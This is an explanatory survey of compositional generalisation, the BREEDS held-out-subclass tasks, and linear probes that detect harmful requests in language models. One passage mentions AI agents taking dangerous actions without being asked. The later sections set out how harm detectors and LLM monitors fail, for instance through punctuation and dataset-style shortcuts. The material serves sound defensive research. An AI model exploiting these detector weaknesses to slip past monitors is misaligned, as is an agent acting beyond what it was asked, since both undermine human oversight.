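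Uselis and colleagues tested how this structure relates to accuracy by training a probe for each attribute on 10% of the combinations and testing it on another 10%. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on the unseen combinations. The relationship held when they varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened where most encoders were almost perfect. It also held for readouts made from text, including on a dataset of unusual adjective-noun pairs. They show the relationship in scatter plots but don't state a correlation coefficient, so its direction is clearer than its strength. Better encoders may also score higher on both measures for some other reason.

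### How many combinations training needs

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied how this structure develops. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on images with two labelled attributes and controlled which combinations occurred. In a basic test, each attribute had three values and training covered six of the nine combinations. Accuracy was close to 100% on those six. On the other three, it fell by about 78% for recognising coloured digits, but by only 3% for recognising a shape's orientation in another dataset. The researchers used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network, so these results are optimistic.

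Even with four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations was 60% to 80% lower than on seen ones. This experiment was an especially hard case because each value of one attribute appeared with only one value of the other, and more such images cannot separate the two attributes. Similarly, more photographs of the same breeds did not improve transfer in the linear model of dogs and cats.

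Adding combinations helped much more. The table shows the typical pattern. A balanced probe is trained on images of all combinations to test whether the network's representations contain the attributes at all.

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a balanced probe | Fit of the additive form | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Poor | Around chance |
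| 25% to 75% | About 100% | Partial | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | About 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

The middle row resembles the example with the large interaction term, where a readout trained on all four cells classified the blue ball correctly but one trained on only three did not.

When the representation of each combination is a sum of attribute vectors, a readout can be trained on far fewer combinations. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough if the attribute vectors are linearly independent, apart from one unavoidable dependence. Suppose the training data contain red cubes, red balls, green balls, green cones, blue cones and blue cubes, but no blue balls. The representation of a blue ball equals that of a blue cone plus that of a green ball minus that of a green cone. With two attributes of ten values each, 20 of the 100 combinations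 are enough.

This result does not require orthogonal directions, because one can calculate the representations of the missing combinations and include them when fitting the readout. In the example with the red ball at (2.5, −1), the formula gives the correct position of the blue ball, and a readout fitted to all four points separates the colours. Ordinary training fits the readout to only three cells, so it does require orthogonal directions.

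A network may thus need most of the combinations to develop additive representations, although a readout needs only a few to use them. Developers can partly avoid needing so many combinations by starting with a pretrained encoder. With two combinations per value, the best encoder exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute in every dataset. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but no encoder was perfect. All the pretrained encoders did better than the network trained from scratch, and probes on all of them still improved with more combinations. Even in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never occur.

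### The reach of the result

The word "requires" in the 2026 paper's title holds only under exact stability, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. Without exact stability, a system can classify every combination correctly even if its representations are not sums. They constructed examples with perfect classification and an R² as low as 0.32. The small interaction term in the table above also breaks the additive form without causing an error. A low R², such as 0.5, therefore does not prove that an encoder will fail on new combinations.

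The theorem also assumes a fixed encoder whose readouts are trained many times on different supports. In practice, developers usually train an encoder once, on one dataset, which also shapes its representations. The measurements on attributes with more than two values test a natural extension of the theorem that the proof does not cover.

The theorem covers only new combinations of known values. It does not cover a purple ball if training included only red and blue objects, because those supply u(ball) but not u(purple). A readout may still handle purple by its place among the known hues, but the theorem does not assume that the encoder arranges colours by hue. Any component specific to Dalmatians would also be a new value. Breeds and categories cannot be combined freely, since no cat is a poodle, so the theorem does not explain the orthogonality that Park and colleagues found between a category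 and its refinements.

Finally, the grid assigns one set of values to the whole image and ignores which attribute belongs to which object. If an encoder simply added the vectors for everything in a scene, a red cube beside a blue ball would give

u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(ball)

If an encoder represents a scene by adding the attribute vectors of all its objects, a red cube beside a blue ball gives the same total as a blue cube beside a red ball, so no readout could distinguish the two scenes. Researchers call this the binding problem. An encoder can represent single objects as sums of their attribute vectors and still fail to distinguish scenes with several objects.

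### Evidence on disentangled representations

A representation is disentangled if separate parts of it encode separate attributes, for instance one number for colour and another for shape. Many researchers expected such representations to make it easy for models to handle new combinations of attributes. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021) using variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it.

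When the training data lacked only one narrow combination, such as ellipses of a certain size and angle in one corner, all the networks could reconstruct it. When the data contained no squares on the right half of the image, every network failed, although the data included squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The degree of disentanglement did not affect whether a network succeeded, only the kind of error it made. Entangled networks tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there. Even a decoder that received the exact attribute values as input failed to draw the missing squares.

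*Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022) tested learned representations on random splits of the combinations. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), this study and the work by Montero and colleagues found that disentanglement in variational autoencoders was uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with success on new combinations.

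Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, examined why a network can fail on new combinations even when its inputs encode each attribute separately. Their network received two separately encoded coordinates and had to draw a blob at that position. Training covered every horizontal and every vertical coordinate but no position in the centre of the image. When given a central position, the network drew several blobs, combining images it had memorised. Its later layers had mixed the two coordinates back together. The network did much better when constraints on its design or specially chosen training data forced it to turn each coordinate into its own pattern of pixels. However, drawing an image is harder than classifying one, since a colour readout needs only a single correct score.

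Studies of pretrained image encoders have been more favourable. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) describes fine-tuning several of them, including CLIP and DINOv2, on data in which each shape occurred in only two colours. Models that separated shape from colour more cleanly did better on new stimuli. Uselis and colleagues cite a similar correlation among CLIP models on unusual pairs of adjectives and nouns. However, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation unclear.

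Part of the disagreement may come from measuring disentanglement on familiar combinations. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, trained networks whose representations were almost perfectly disentangled, then tested them on squares in the right half of the image, a combination left out of training. The encoder placed these squares among the representations of familiar combinations, and the networks typically drew another shape, such as an ellipse, in the correct position. The disentanglement did not extend to the new combination. In a grid of two colours and two shapes, any three representations fit the additive form exactly, so only the fourth can reveal an interaction.

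## Image classifiers tested on subclasses left out of training

The best-known tests of image classifiers on held-out instances are the BREEDS tasks. Santurkar and colleagues built them in 2020 from ImageNet, which sorts photographs into a thousand narrow classes such as "bloodhound" and "papillon". They grouped these classes into broad categories, which they call superclasses, and treated each original class as an instance, or subclass. In one task, the classifier trains on bloodhounds and Pekinese as examples of dogs and is tested on Great Pyrenees and papillons.

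All the pictures come from one dataset, so a fall in accuracy can't be due to differences in how two datasets were put together. If the new photographs had come from another source, the cameras or the choice of pictures might have caused the fall, rather than the breeds.

### How BREEDS forms its categories

ImageNet's classes already belong to the WordNet hierarchy, but WordNet groups them by meaning, and things with related meanings may not look alike. For example, it groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings". Its branch for dogs is 25 times as large as its branch for cats, so depth in the hierarchy is a poor guide to how specific a category is. A class can also have several parents. In an earlier automatic grouping based on WordNet, "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 classes, so a picture of a bow tie had two correct labels.

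Santurkar and colleagues repaired the hierarchy by hand, deleting groupings with no visual basis, moving categories of similar breadth to the same depth, giving every class a single parent and dropping classes that fitted nowhere. This largely rules out failures that occur only because a category's members look nothing alike or because a picture belongs to two categories. Some odd groupings remain. In Entity-30, "footwear" includes a maillot, which is a swimsuit. The training subclasses of "fruit" are strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and apples, while the held-out ones include corn and acorns.

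Every category in a task has the same number of instances, so none benefits from better coverage. A random draw assigns half of each category's instances to training and half to the test, so the researchers can't pick easy or hard cases.

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether crowd workers could see that the held-out pictures belonged with the others, since the tasks would mean little if people failed at them too. Each worker saw two groups of 20 pictures and sorted 12 new pictures between them. The researchers left out the category names so that workers would go by appearance rather than by what they knew about the category. Workers lost little accuracy on held-out kinds, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the loss was within the margin of error. They also did better on these tasks than on similar ones from the unrepaired WordNet.

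The study shows that the categories look coherent to people, but not that a person could learn "dog" from two breeds, since a worker who recognises a group as dogs can draw on years of seeing other dogs.

### How much accuracy falls

Santurkar and colleagues trained six standard networks from scratch, using only the category labels. In most cases, accuracy fell by more than 30 points on subclasses left out of training. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in percent, and the last column shows its accuracy after the last layer was retrained on held-out subclasses.

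| Task | Categories | Seen and held-out kinds per category | Seen kinds | Held-out kinds | Held-out kinds, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 + 10 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 + 4 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 + 2 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 2 + 2 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 |

The crowd workers chose between two categories at a time, which is easier than choosing among 17. On the same two-way choices, the best network did better than the workers on subclasses included in its training but worse on those left out.

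Networks that were more accurate on seen kinds also tended to keep a larger share of that accuracy on held-out kinds. On Entity-13, a ResNet-18 kept 68% of its accuracy and the slightly more accurate ResNet-34 kept 69%. Gains of this size would close the gap between seen and held-out kinds very slowly.

The result also depends on which kinds are held out. Santurkar and colleagues made harder splits by drawing the held-out kinds from different branches of the hierarchy than the seen kinds, and easier splits by drawing them from the same branches. Accuracy on seen kinds was nearly the same on both, but accuracy on held-out kinds was considerably lower on the harder splits.

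### Readout or representation?

A classifier might fail on papillons because its representation lacks the features that would identify them as dogs, or because its last layer, a linear readout, gives those features the wrong weights. To separate these explanations, Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each trained network on labelled pictures of the held-out subclasses.

Retraining the readout raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on held-out kinds in Living-17 from 58% to 86%, recovering 28 of the 34 points it had lost. The network's representation therefore already separated most of the held-out animals by category, but the original readout could not use that separation. On Entity-13, retraining recovered only 17 of 29 points. Networks trained from the start on the held-out kinds did better still, so the original representation also lacks some features needed to classify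 them.

The readout was retrained on labelled papillons, so it could use features specific to papillons instead of those they share with bloodhounds. We therefore can't conclude that a better readout trained on the original data could have recovered the same 28 points. Retraining the last layer is closer to the ordinary decoder in the experiments by Bernardi and colleagues, which can succeed without a common component, than to their cross-condition test. Retraining the readout on papillons and testing it on Great Pyrenees would give a sharper diagnosis.

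After the readout was retrained with examples of the new subclasses, accuracy was about the same on the easy, random and hard splits. The representation was about equally useful for near and distant subclasses, so distance mainly affected whether the old readout still worked.

### The effect of more kinds

In the linear model, adding breeds to the training set helps it classify a Dalmatian, but adding photographs of the same breeds does not. Su and colleagues tested whether adding subclasses helps networks trained from scratch, using 25 broad ImageNet categories. They fixed the number of training images per category, so adding subclasses left fewer images of each.

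A ResNet-50 trained on one kind per category classified 26% of pictures of held-out kinds correctly. Accuracy rose to 36% with two kinds, 44% with three and 46% with four. Accuracy on seen kinds rose much less, from 80% to 86%. The upward trend agrees with the linear model, although the fourth kind added little and each figure comes from a single training run.

When Su and colleagues trained on every kind that wasn't held out, the drop in accuracy from seen to held-out kinds varied widely between categories. For dogs, with 117 kinds in training, accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%. For fungi, with one kind in training, it fell from 71% to 17%. For big cats, with three, it fell from 96% to 5%, which is about chance. One possible reason for the big cat result is that the task has a separate category for other cats, which a held-out big cat may resemble more than the three in training.

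The number of kinds seen in training only roughly predicts how well the network handles held-out kinds in any one category. The network trained on 11 kinds of vegetable and 8 of amphibian, yet it correctly classified about 50% of held-out vegetables and 82% of held-out amphibians. Training on kinds that look alike helps less than training on kinds that differ, as the linear model also implies.

Accuracy falls much less on unseen subclasses when training covers many subclasses of each category. On iNaturalist, Su and colleagues trained networks to recognise 25 orders of living things from an average of 137 species each. A ResNet-50 was 76% accurate on species seen in training and 64% accurate on held-out ones, a loss of 13 points, compared with 32 points on Living-17.

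### Confidence on held-out kinds

A classifier's errors on new kinds are more troublesome when its confidence stays high. The ResNet-50 that Su and colleagues trained on Living-17 lost 32 percentage points of accuracy on held-out kinds, but its average confidence fell by only 9 points, from 93% to 84%.

For comparison, Su and colleagues applied blur, noise and other corruptions to pictures of kinds seen in training until accuracy fell by as much as it had on held-out kinds. On Living-17, the corruptions lowered confidence by an average of 19 points, about twice as much as the held-out kinds did. A photograph of a papillon is clear and ordinary, so its quality doesn't lower the network's confidence.

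Held-out kinds did not stand out in the network's representation either. Su and colleagues measured how far each picture lay from the nearest cluster of training examples, and held-out kinds were slightly closer than new pictures of seen kinds. Su and colleagues suggest that training on category labels pulls the seen kinds of a category together and draws held-out kinds into the same clusters. A picture of a held-out big cat can therefore be close to a training cluster even when that cluster is the wrong one.

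Low confidence was a somewhat better signal, but still too weak to use. On the ImageNet-based tasks, a threshold that flagged 5% of pictures of seen kinds flagged only 12% to 16% of pictures of held-out kinds. Adjusting the confidence scores on seen kinds left most of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy on held-out kinds. On Living-17, the average mismatch fell from 28 points to 20, compared with 2 points on seen kinds.

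### Training against noise and texture

Santurkar and colleagues tried several training methods that make networks less sensitive to changes in the picture. They reasoned that a network unable to rely on fragile features would have to use others, which might apply to more subclasses. Adversarial training uses pictures with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. Random erasing hides a block of each picture, Gaussian noise adds random speckle, and stylised training changes the textures so that shape becomes more useful. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Living-17.

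| Training method | Seen kinds | Held-out kinds | Held-out kinds, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0 | 58.2 | 83.4 |
| Random erasing | 93.1 | 59.6 | 85.1 |
| Adversarial, weaker setting | 90.4 | 55.8 | 83.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.1 | 46.2 | 77.3 |
| Stylised pictures | 79.2 | 44.0 | 72.7 |

The margin of error for held-out kinds is more than 2 points, so even the gain from random erasing may be chance. Gaussian noise and stylised training clearly lowered accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues infer from the stylised results that texture may be important for these tasks, which is plausible for animals that differ in fur, scales and feathers. They note that they did little tuning, so weaker noise might have done less harm.

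Adversarial training had a larger advantage over standard training after the last layer was retrained. For a ResNet-50 on Nonliving-26, accuracy on held-out subclasses was 42.6% with adversarial training and 41.8% with standard training before the last layer was retrained, and 78.8% and 76.6% afterward. Adversarial training seems to have improved the representation slightly, but this barely improved accuracy with the original last layer, which was trained on the seen subclasses.

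### Keeping the differences within a category

Bukchin, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels*, tried to preserve finer distinctions when training on broad labels. They combined the usual classification loss with a contrastive loss, which brings two altered copies of the same picture together and pushes different pictures of the same category apart. The two losses conflict because the classification loss pulls all dog pictures towards the weight vector for "dog", while the contrastive loss spreads them out.

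To solve this, they applied the contrastive loss only to each picture's direction around the weight vector, ignoring its distance from that vector. Pictures of dogs can then spread out in a ring around the "dog" vector without moving away from it. In terms of the linear model, the method is meant to keep the instance components without weakening the common one.

In the test, the network received one labelled picture of each narrow class and then classified new pictures into those classes. On Living-17, with 68 classes to choose from, the method was right 45% of the time, compared with 37% for the better of two networks trained only on broad labels. A network trained on the narrow labels reached 59%.

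Bukchin and colleagues also ran this test on kinds absent from training, using the easier and harder splits from BREEDS. Their method reached 47.5% on the easier split, compared with 43.1% for training on broad labels alone, and 40.7% on the harder split, compared with 36.7%. So it helped the representation tell the new kinds apart.

The score measures whether one labelled papillon is enough to find other papillons, whereas the BREEDS test supplies no labelled papillons and only requires the classifier to label them "dog". A representation could improve at the first task without improving at the second. In the linear model, longer instance components even reduce the Dalmatian's share of a seen dog's margin.

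### Training on the hierarchy itself

Another approach also trains the network on broader categories than the task requires. In *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021) attached several readouts to a ResNet-18. The first might predict "mammal", the next "carnivore" and the last "dog". A picture is used to train a later readout only if the earlier ones classified it correctly. The researchers hoped that learning what mammals share would make the network depend less on the particular breeds in its training data.

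The method raised accuracy on held-out kinds from 57.0% to 60.5% on Living-17, from 42.1% to 42.9% on Nonliving-26 and from 49.6% to 50.3% on Entity-30. It also raised accuracy by about 3 points on each of two other sets of held-out kinds for Living-17. An older way of training on the same hierarchy gave about half of the improvement on the standard Living-17 split, so some of that improvement comes from the additional labels rather than from the method itself.

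Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how serious the errors were by counting the steps in the hierarchy between the predicted category and the true one. On Living-17, the average over all pictures, with correct answers counted as zero, fell by around 11%. Most of this drop came from fewer errors, since the error rate fell by about 8%. The average distance per error therefore fell by only about 3%.

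None of these remedies comes close to closing a gap of 30 points or more.

### Rare instances in the training data

Many papers study a related problem, in which a subclass is present in the training data but rare. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, only 6% of the blond people are men, and a standard classifier for blond hair often fails on them. Sohoni and colleagues proposed a method called GEORGE for cases where the subclasses are unlabelled. It trains an ordinary classifier, clusters the examples in each category by their representations in that classifier, and treats each cluster as a subclass. It then trains a second classifier to do as well as possible on whichever cluster it handles worst.

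If the instances are known, the quantity to minimise is

max over z of (1/n_z) · (sum of the losses on training examples of instance z)

where n_z is the number of training examples of instance z. A rare instance counts as much as a common one, because each has its own average.

GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 63% to 76% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 54% on CelebA. Training with the true subclass labels gave 89% on CelebA. Cluster quality explains most of that gap, since GEORGE reached 87% when it used clusters from a better pretrained network. On the skin-lesion task, the method made almost no difference.

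This approach doesn't apply directly to papillons that are absent from training, because n_z is zero for them. There is no average loss to include in the maximum and no example to give more weight. Clustering can't supply the missing average either, because it only divides existing examples. Equalising the losses on bloodhounds and Pekinese might still discourage a shortcut that works for only one of them, but not one that works for both and fails on papillons.

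Methods that change what the network learns, without needing examples of each group, can in principle apply both to subclasses left out of training and to groups on which a classifier has low accuracy. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reports that generative classifiers, which also did better on left-out subclasses, reached 79% accuracy on their worst group in Waterbirds, against 33% for the best discriminative method. On text comments, the gain was smaller, from 58% to 61%, and average accuracy was about 10 points lower than with the discriminative methods.

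### Encoders of 2025 and 2026

Newer network designs have not solved the BREEDS tasks when trained on the same data. In 2026, Su and colleagues trained five networks from scratch on Living-17. ConvNeXt-T, a more modern design than ResNet-50, correctly classified 57% of pictures of held-out kinds. Their ResNet-50 did equally well, and the ResNet-50 from 2020 scored about the same. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, reached only 43%. It was also the least accurate of the five on seen kinds, at 80%, so its low score may reflect poor learning from about 40,000 pictures rather than a specific weakness with held-out kinds.

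The strongest image encoders instead learn from very large image collections before developers add a readout. The advantage of a linear probe over fine-tuning extends beyond Living-17. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, the probe averaged 66% accuracy over ten test sets whose images differed from the training data, against 59% for fine-tuning.

Direct results for the newest encoders on the BREEDS splits are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from a different task, grouping animal photographs without labels. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) compares several encoders on this task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true groups, DINOv3 averaged 0.82 and DINOv2 0.77, while CLIP, SigLIP and BioCLIP 2 scored between 0.60 and 0.65. An encoder that scores well separates kinds of animal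 clearly, but a readout trained on two kinds from a category might still reject a third, because the encoder could put each kind in its own tight cluster and place the clusters of one category far apart.

A high score on Living-17 would also not necessarily show that these encoders can generalise to unseen kinds. Its held-out kinds include Siamese cats, chimpanzees and gorillas, which are common on the web, often with their names beside them. *LAION-C* (2025) makes a similar point about test sets of unusual image styles, whose designers chose images that differed from ImageNet, and describes how far web-scale models generalise as underexplored. Without searching the pretraining data, nobody can say exactly how many pictures of each kind an encoder has processed, but it is safest to assume that no BREEDS subclass is new to a web-scale model.

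In the control experiment by Su and colleagues, pretraining without the held-out kinds barely changed the gap in accuracy but made those kinds easier to detect. The distance measure that had failed completely now ranked a held-out picture as more unusual than a seen one 75% of the time, and confidence fell by 14 points instead of 11. So the held-out pictures were distinguishable in this network's representation, but its readout classified them hardly any better.

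This was one network, pretrained on far less data than the encoders of 2025 and 2026. Broader data might teach an encoder more about what the members of a category share. A strict test would need subclasses that the pretraining data cannot contain, such as species first photographed after developers collected it.

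## Detecting kinds of harm left out of training

A developer who wants to detect the general category of harmful requests can label instances such as fraud, hate and violence, but users will also ask for help with kinds of harm that nobody labelled. A common detector is a linear probe on a language model's activations. The model's pretraining data almost certainly covered the kinds of harm left out of the probe's training, so the test is whether a probe trained on labels for some kinds also detects others.

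In experiments on harm, the harmful and harmless requests usually come from different datasets, which different people wrote for different purposes. Any difference between the harmful requests and the harmless contrast set, including topic, phrasing and punctuation, can then act as a shortcut feature for harm. The BREEDS tasks avoid this problem because all their photographs come from one collection.

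### One direction for 55 kinds of harm

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The probes used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts of its kind and ten ordinary instructions from the public dataset Alpaca, which served as the safe baseline for every kind.

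Shah and colleagues then measured how much the 55 weight vectors had in common. At every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' energy (the sum of their squared lengths). This seems to suggest that harm has a strong common component, in which case a probe trained on some kinds should recognise the rest.

The probes' accuracy averaged 0.90 on test data from the same sources but fell to 0.65 on two new datasets, HarmBench (harmful requests) and GSM8K (school maths problems). In the second test, a prompt counted as harmful if any of the 55 probes classified it as harmful. The probes missed many of the harmful requests, especially at the earliest and latest layers, even though these should have been easy to tell apart from school maths. HarmBench was not chosen to contain new kinds of harm, so the drop is evidence about new datasets rather than held-out kinds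 of harm.

A direction can be common to all 55 probes without representing harm, because every probe was trained against the same safe baseline. Suppose the 55 kinds have nothing in common, so that their average representations s₁ to s₅₅ are orthogonal and have the same squared length S. Let a be the average of the safe prompts, orthogonal to all of them and with squared length A. If each probe points from the safe average to its own kind, its direction is sᵢ − a. The share of the energy along the best single direction is then

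(S + 55A) / (55(S + A))

This is 51% when A = S, even though the kinds of harm share nothing, and 95% when A = 19S. To produce the reported figure alone, the safe baseline would have to be more than four times as long as the component for each kind. But all the harmful prompts come from one dataset of questions, and any style or range of topics that they share and the Alpaca instructions lack adds to the common direction in the same way.

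The small samples make this worse, because a probe with thousands of activation coordinates can fit almost any labelling of 20 prompts. If the ten Alpaca prompts happen to be unusually short, all 55 probes can learn that short prompts are safe. The test set was a tenth of the data, or two prompts' worth per kind of harm, and had the same differences in style as the training data. The probes could therefore score 0.90 by recognising the source of a prompt and then fail when both sources changed.

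Two results from Shah and colleagues fit this explanation. The probes' weight vectors did not cluster by the dataset's broader groups of harm, though one might expect them to if each had captured what distinguishes its kind of harm from the others. When the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe, accuracy fell only to about 0.87. The harmful and safe prompts therefore differed in more than one direction, and nothing in the training data indicated which of those differences was harm.

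### What probes learn from the contrast set

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes detect harm. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to separate harmful questions from Alpaca instructions, was 99.5% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets but recognised only 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets, usually with over 95% accuracy. We therefore can't tell from the probes' accuracy on those datasets whether they used anything more than wording.

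Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They also had it rephrase these harmless versions. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

| Model | Original test data | Harmless content, same structure | Harmless content, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
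| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes classified most of the harmless prompts as harmful when the prompts kept the original structure, but not after rephrasing. The experiment would have been more complete with rephrased harmful prompts as well, because a probe that classifies anything in GPT-4o's style as harmless would also do well in the last column.

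When Wang and colleagues asked the same Llama model whether HarmBench requests were harmful, it was right 99.5% of the time. As with the image classifiers whose last layer could be retrained, the network could make the distinction even though the probes failed to.

An untrained network provides another check, since it cannot represent harm. In 2026, researchers computed directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 training checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 7B. Each direction ran from the average Alpaca prompt to the average harmful prompt of one kind. Even near the start of training, the directions separated new harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts very well. When the harmless prompts had the same structure as the harmful ones, the untrained network's directions performed close to chance. The high early scores therefore came from differences between the datasets.

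### Which control answers which doubt

A shortcut can be as trivial as a full stop, which ends every prompt in AdvBench but almost none in Alpaca. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that punctuation alone separates the two datasets almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting a direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in each of 12 small models. The mean AUC was 0.982, where 0.5 is chance.

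Removing full stops rules out only that shortcut, so Llorente-Saguer also tested whether the direction depended on other peculiarities of AdvBench, using harmful requests from two datasets that played no part in the fitting. The mean AUC for separating these requests from new Alpaca prompts was 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.962 for JailbreakBench. The third held-out harm benchmark mentioned in the paper's summary is AdvBench itself, with new prompts. These results make it unlikely that the direction depends mainly on the style of one harmful dataset. They don't show transfer to new kinds of harm, because Llorente-Saguer didn't divide the datasets by kind of harm.

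A detector might also respond to alarming words, so Llorente-Saguer tested the direction against the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Surprisingly, these were easier to separate from harmful requests than ordinary Alpaca prompts were, with a mean AUC of 0.975 to 0.998. But the harmful requests came from other datasets, so differences in phrasing may have helped. XSTest is mostly questions, for example, while AdvBench consists of direct instructions.

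A stricter test takes both harmful and harmless prompts from XSTest, which includes harmful counterparts that use the same alarming words as the harmless prompts, such as "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, divided these prompts into eight groups, including figurative language, historical events and privacy. Tsatsos trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the harmful and harmless prompts in the eighth. This method resembles the cross-condition test that Bernardi and colleagues used on brain activity.

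In four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probes' AUC on the left-out groups was 0.878 to 0.931. The best classifier that used only the text reached 0.728. Since the text classifier had the same training and test prompts, the difference is good evidence that the probes used more than surface wording. However, the groups are mostly ways a harmless request can resemble a harmful one, so leaving one out is a different test from leaving out a kind of harm such as fraud or violence.

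The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank when Tsatsos tested both on OR-Bench, using toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. Trained on all of XSTest, the probes had AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in OR-Bench's labels, which came from an automatic moderation process.

The choice of harmless prompts can also hide a failure. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, a 2026 paper on harm detection across languages, a probe trained on English prompts had an AUC of 0.977 in Amharic when the harmless prompts were easy, but 0.561 when they were hard. In French, the AUC was 1.000 with easy prompts and 0.993 with hard ones. If tested with only the easy prompts, the probe would have seemed to work almost equally well in both languages.

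None of these controls shows that a model has a single direction for harm. Llorente-Saguer summarised the same activations in two ways, taking either the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens or only the last token's values. The resulting directions were about 73° apart, yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts well, even on activations summarised the other way. A probe's direction therefore depends partly on how researchers summarise the activations.

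### Leaving out a whole kind of harm

Direct tests on kinds of harm left out of training are less common, and some are too easy to be informative. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) left out each of 14 kinds of harm in turn and reports that probes reached an AUC of 1.00 on every one, but notes that harmful and harmless prompts were almost perfectly separable in that dataset.

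Leaving out a whole dataset is different from leaving out a kind of harm, since one dataset may contain many kinds and several datasets may contain the same kind. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a probe for detecting malicious prompts had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. A change in source alone can therefore lower performance, so a test of held-out kinds should ideally use the same sources for training and testing.

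In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) fine-tuned language models as classifiers and found that training helped more when the training task was similar to the target task. The target task was to detect dangerous actions that an AI agent had taken without being asked. Training on conversations about cyber harm produced 75% of the improvement from training on the target task itself. Other training tasks, including detecting chemical harm, helped less.

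The same study found that a model trained to detect whether a conversation involved a cyber attack also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, even though the question in the prompt was still only about cyber attacks. If the training data contain no other kind of harm labelled "no", the rules "is a cyber attack" and "is harmful" fit equally well. Martin and Roger considered the broader rule a mistake, and further training on general instructions largely corrected it. A developer looking for new kinds of harm might want the broader rule, but these labels don't guarantee that the model will learn it.

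Of the seven harm directions in Olmo 3 7B, those for violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime and other non-violent crime stayed close together for most of training. The direction for privacy violations remained the furthest from the others, with hate speech and discrimination in between. This suggests that a probe trained on violence might transfer better to financial crime than to privacy violations. However, the pattern is weak evidence about how the model represents harm, because all seven directions used Alpaca as their safe baseline and some of the pattern was already present in the untrained network.

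A low score on a held-out kind of harm may also mean that the kind is hard to detect even with training on it. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate direction for each domain, so its results show how well a probe can do when it trains on the kind in question, not how well it transfers between domains. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, exceeded 0.90 for the better models in finance and law. For implicit hate speech, which often contains no hostile words, it reached only the low to mid 0.70s. A probe trained on fraud that scored 0.70 on implicit hate speech would therefore do almost as well as one trained on implicit hate speech itself.

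### Choosing a threshold for a new kind

AUC measures how well a detector ranks prompts, but a filter also needs a threshold above which it blocks them. Two detectors with nearly the same AUC can differ in how many harmful prompts they catch at a useful threshold. When Llorente-Saguer set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the direction with an AUC of 0.982 caught 80% of harmful prompts on average. A simpler direction, the difference between the two averages, had an AUC of 0.975 and caught 71%. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.94 and caught 30%.

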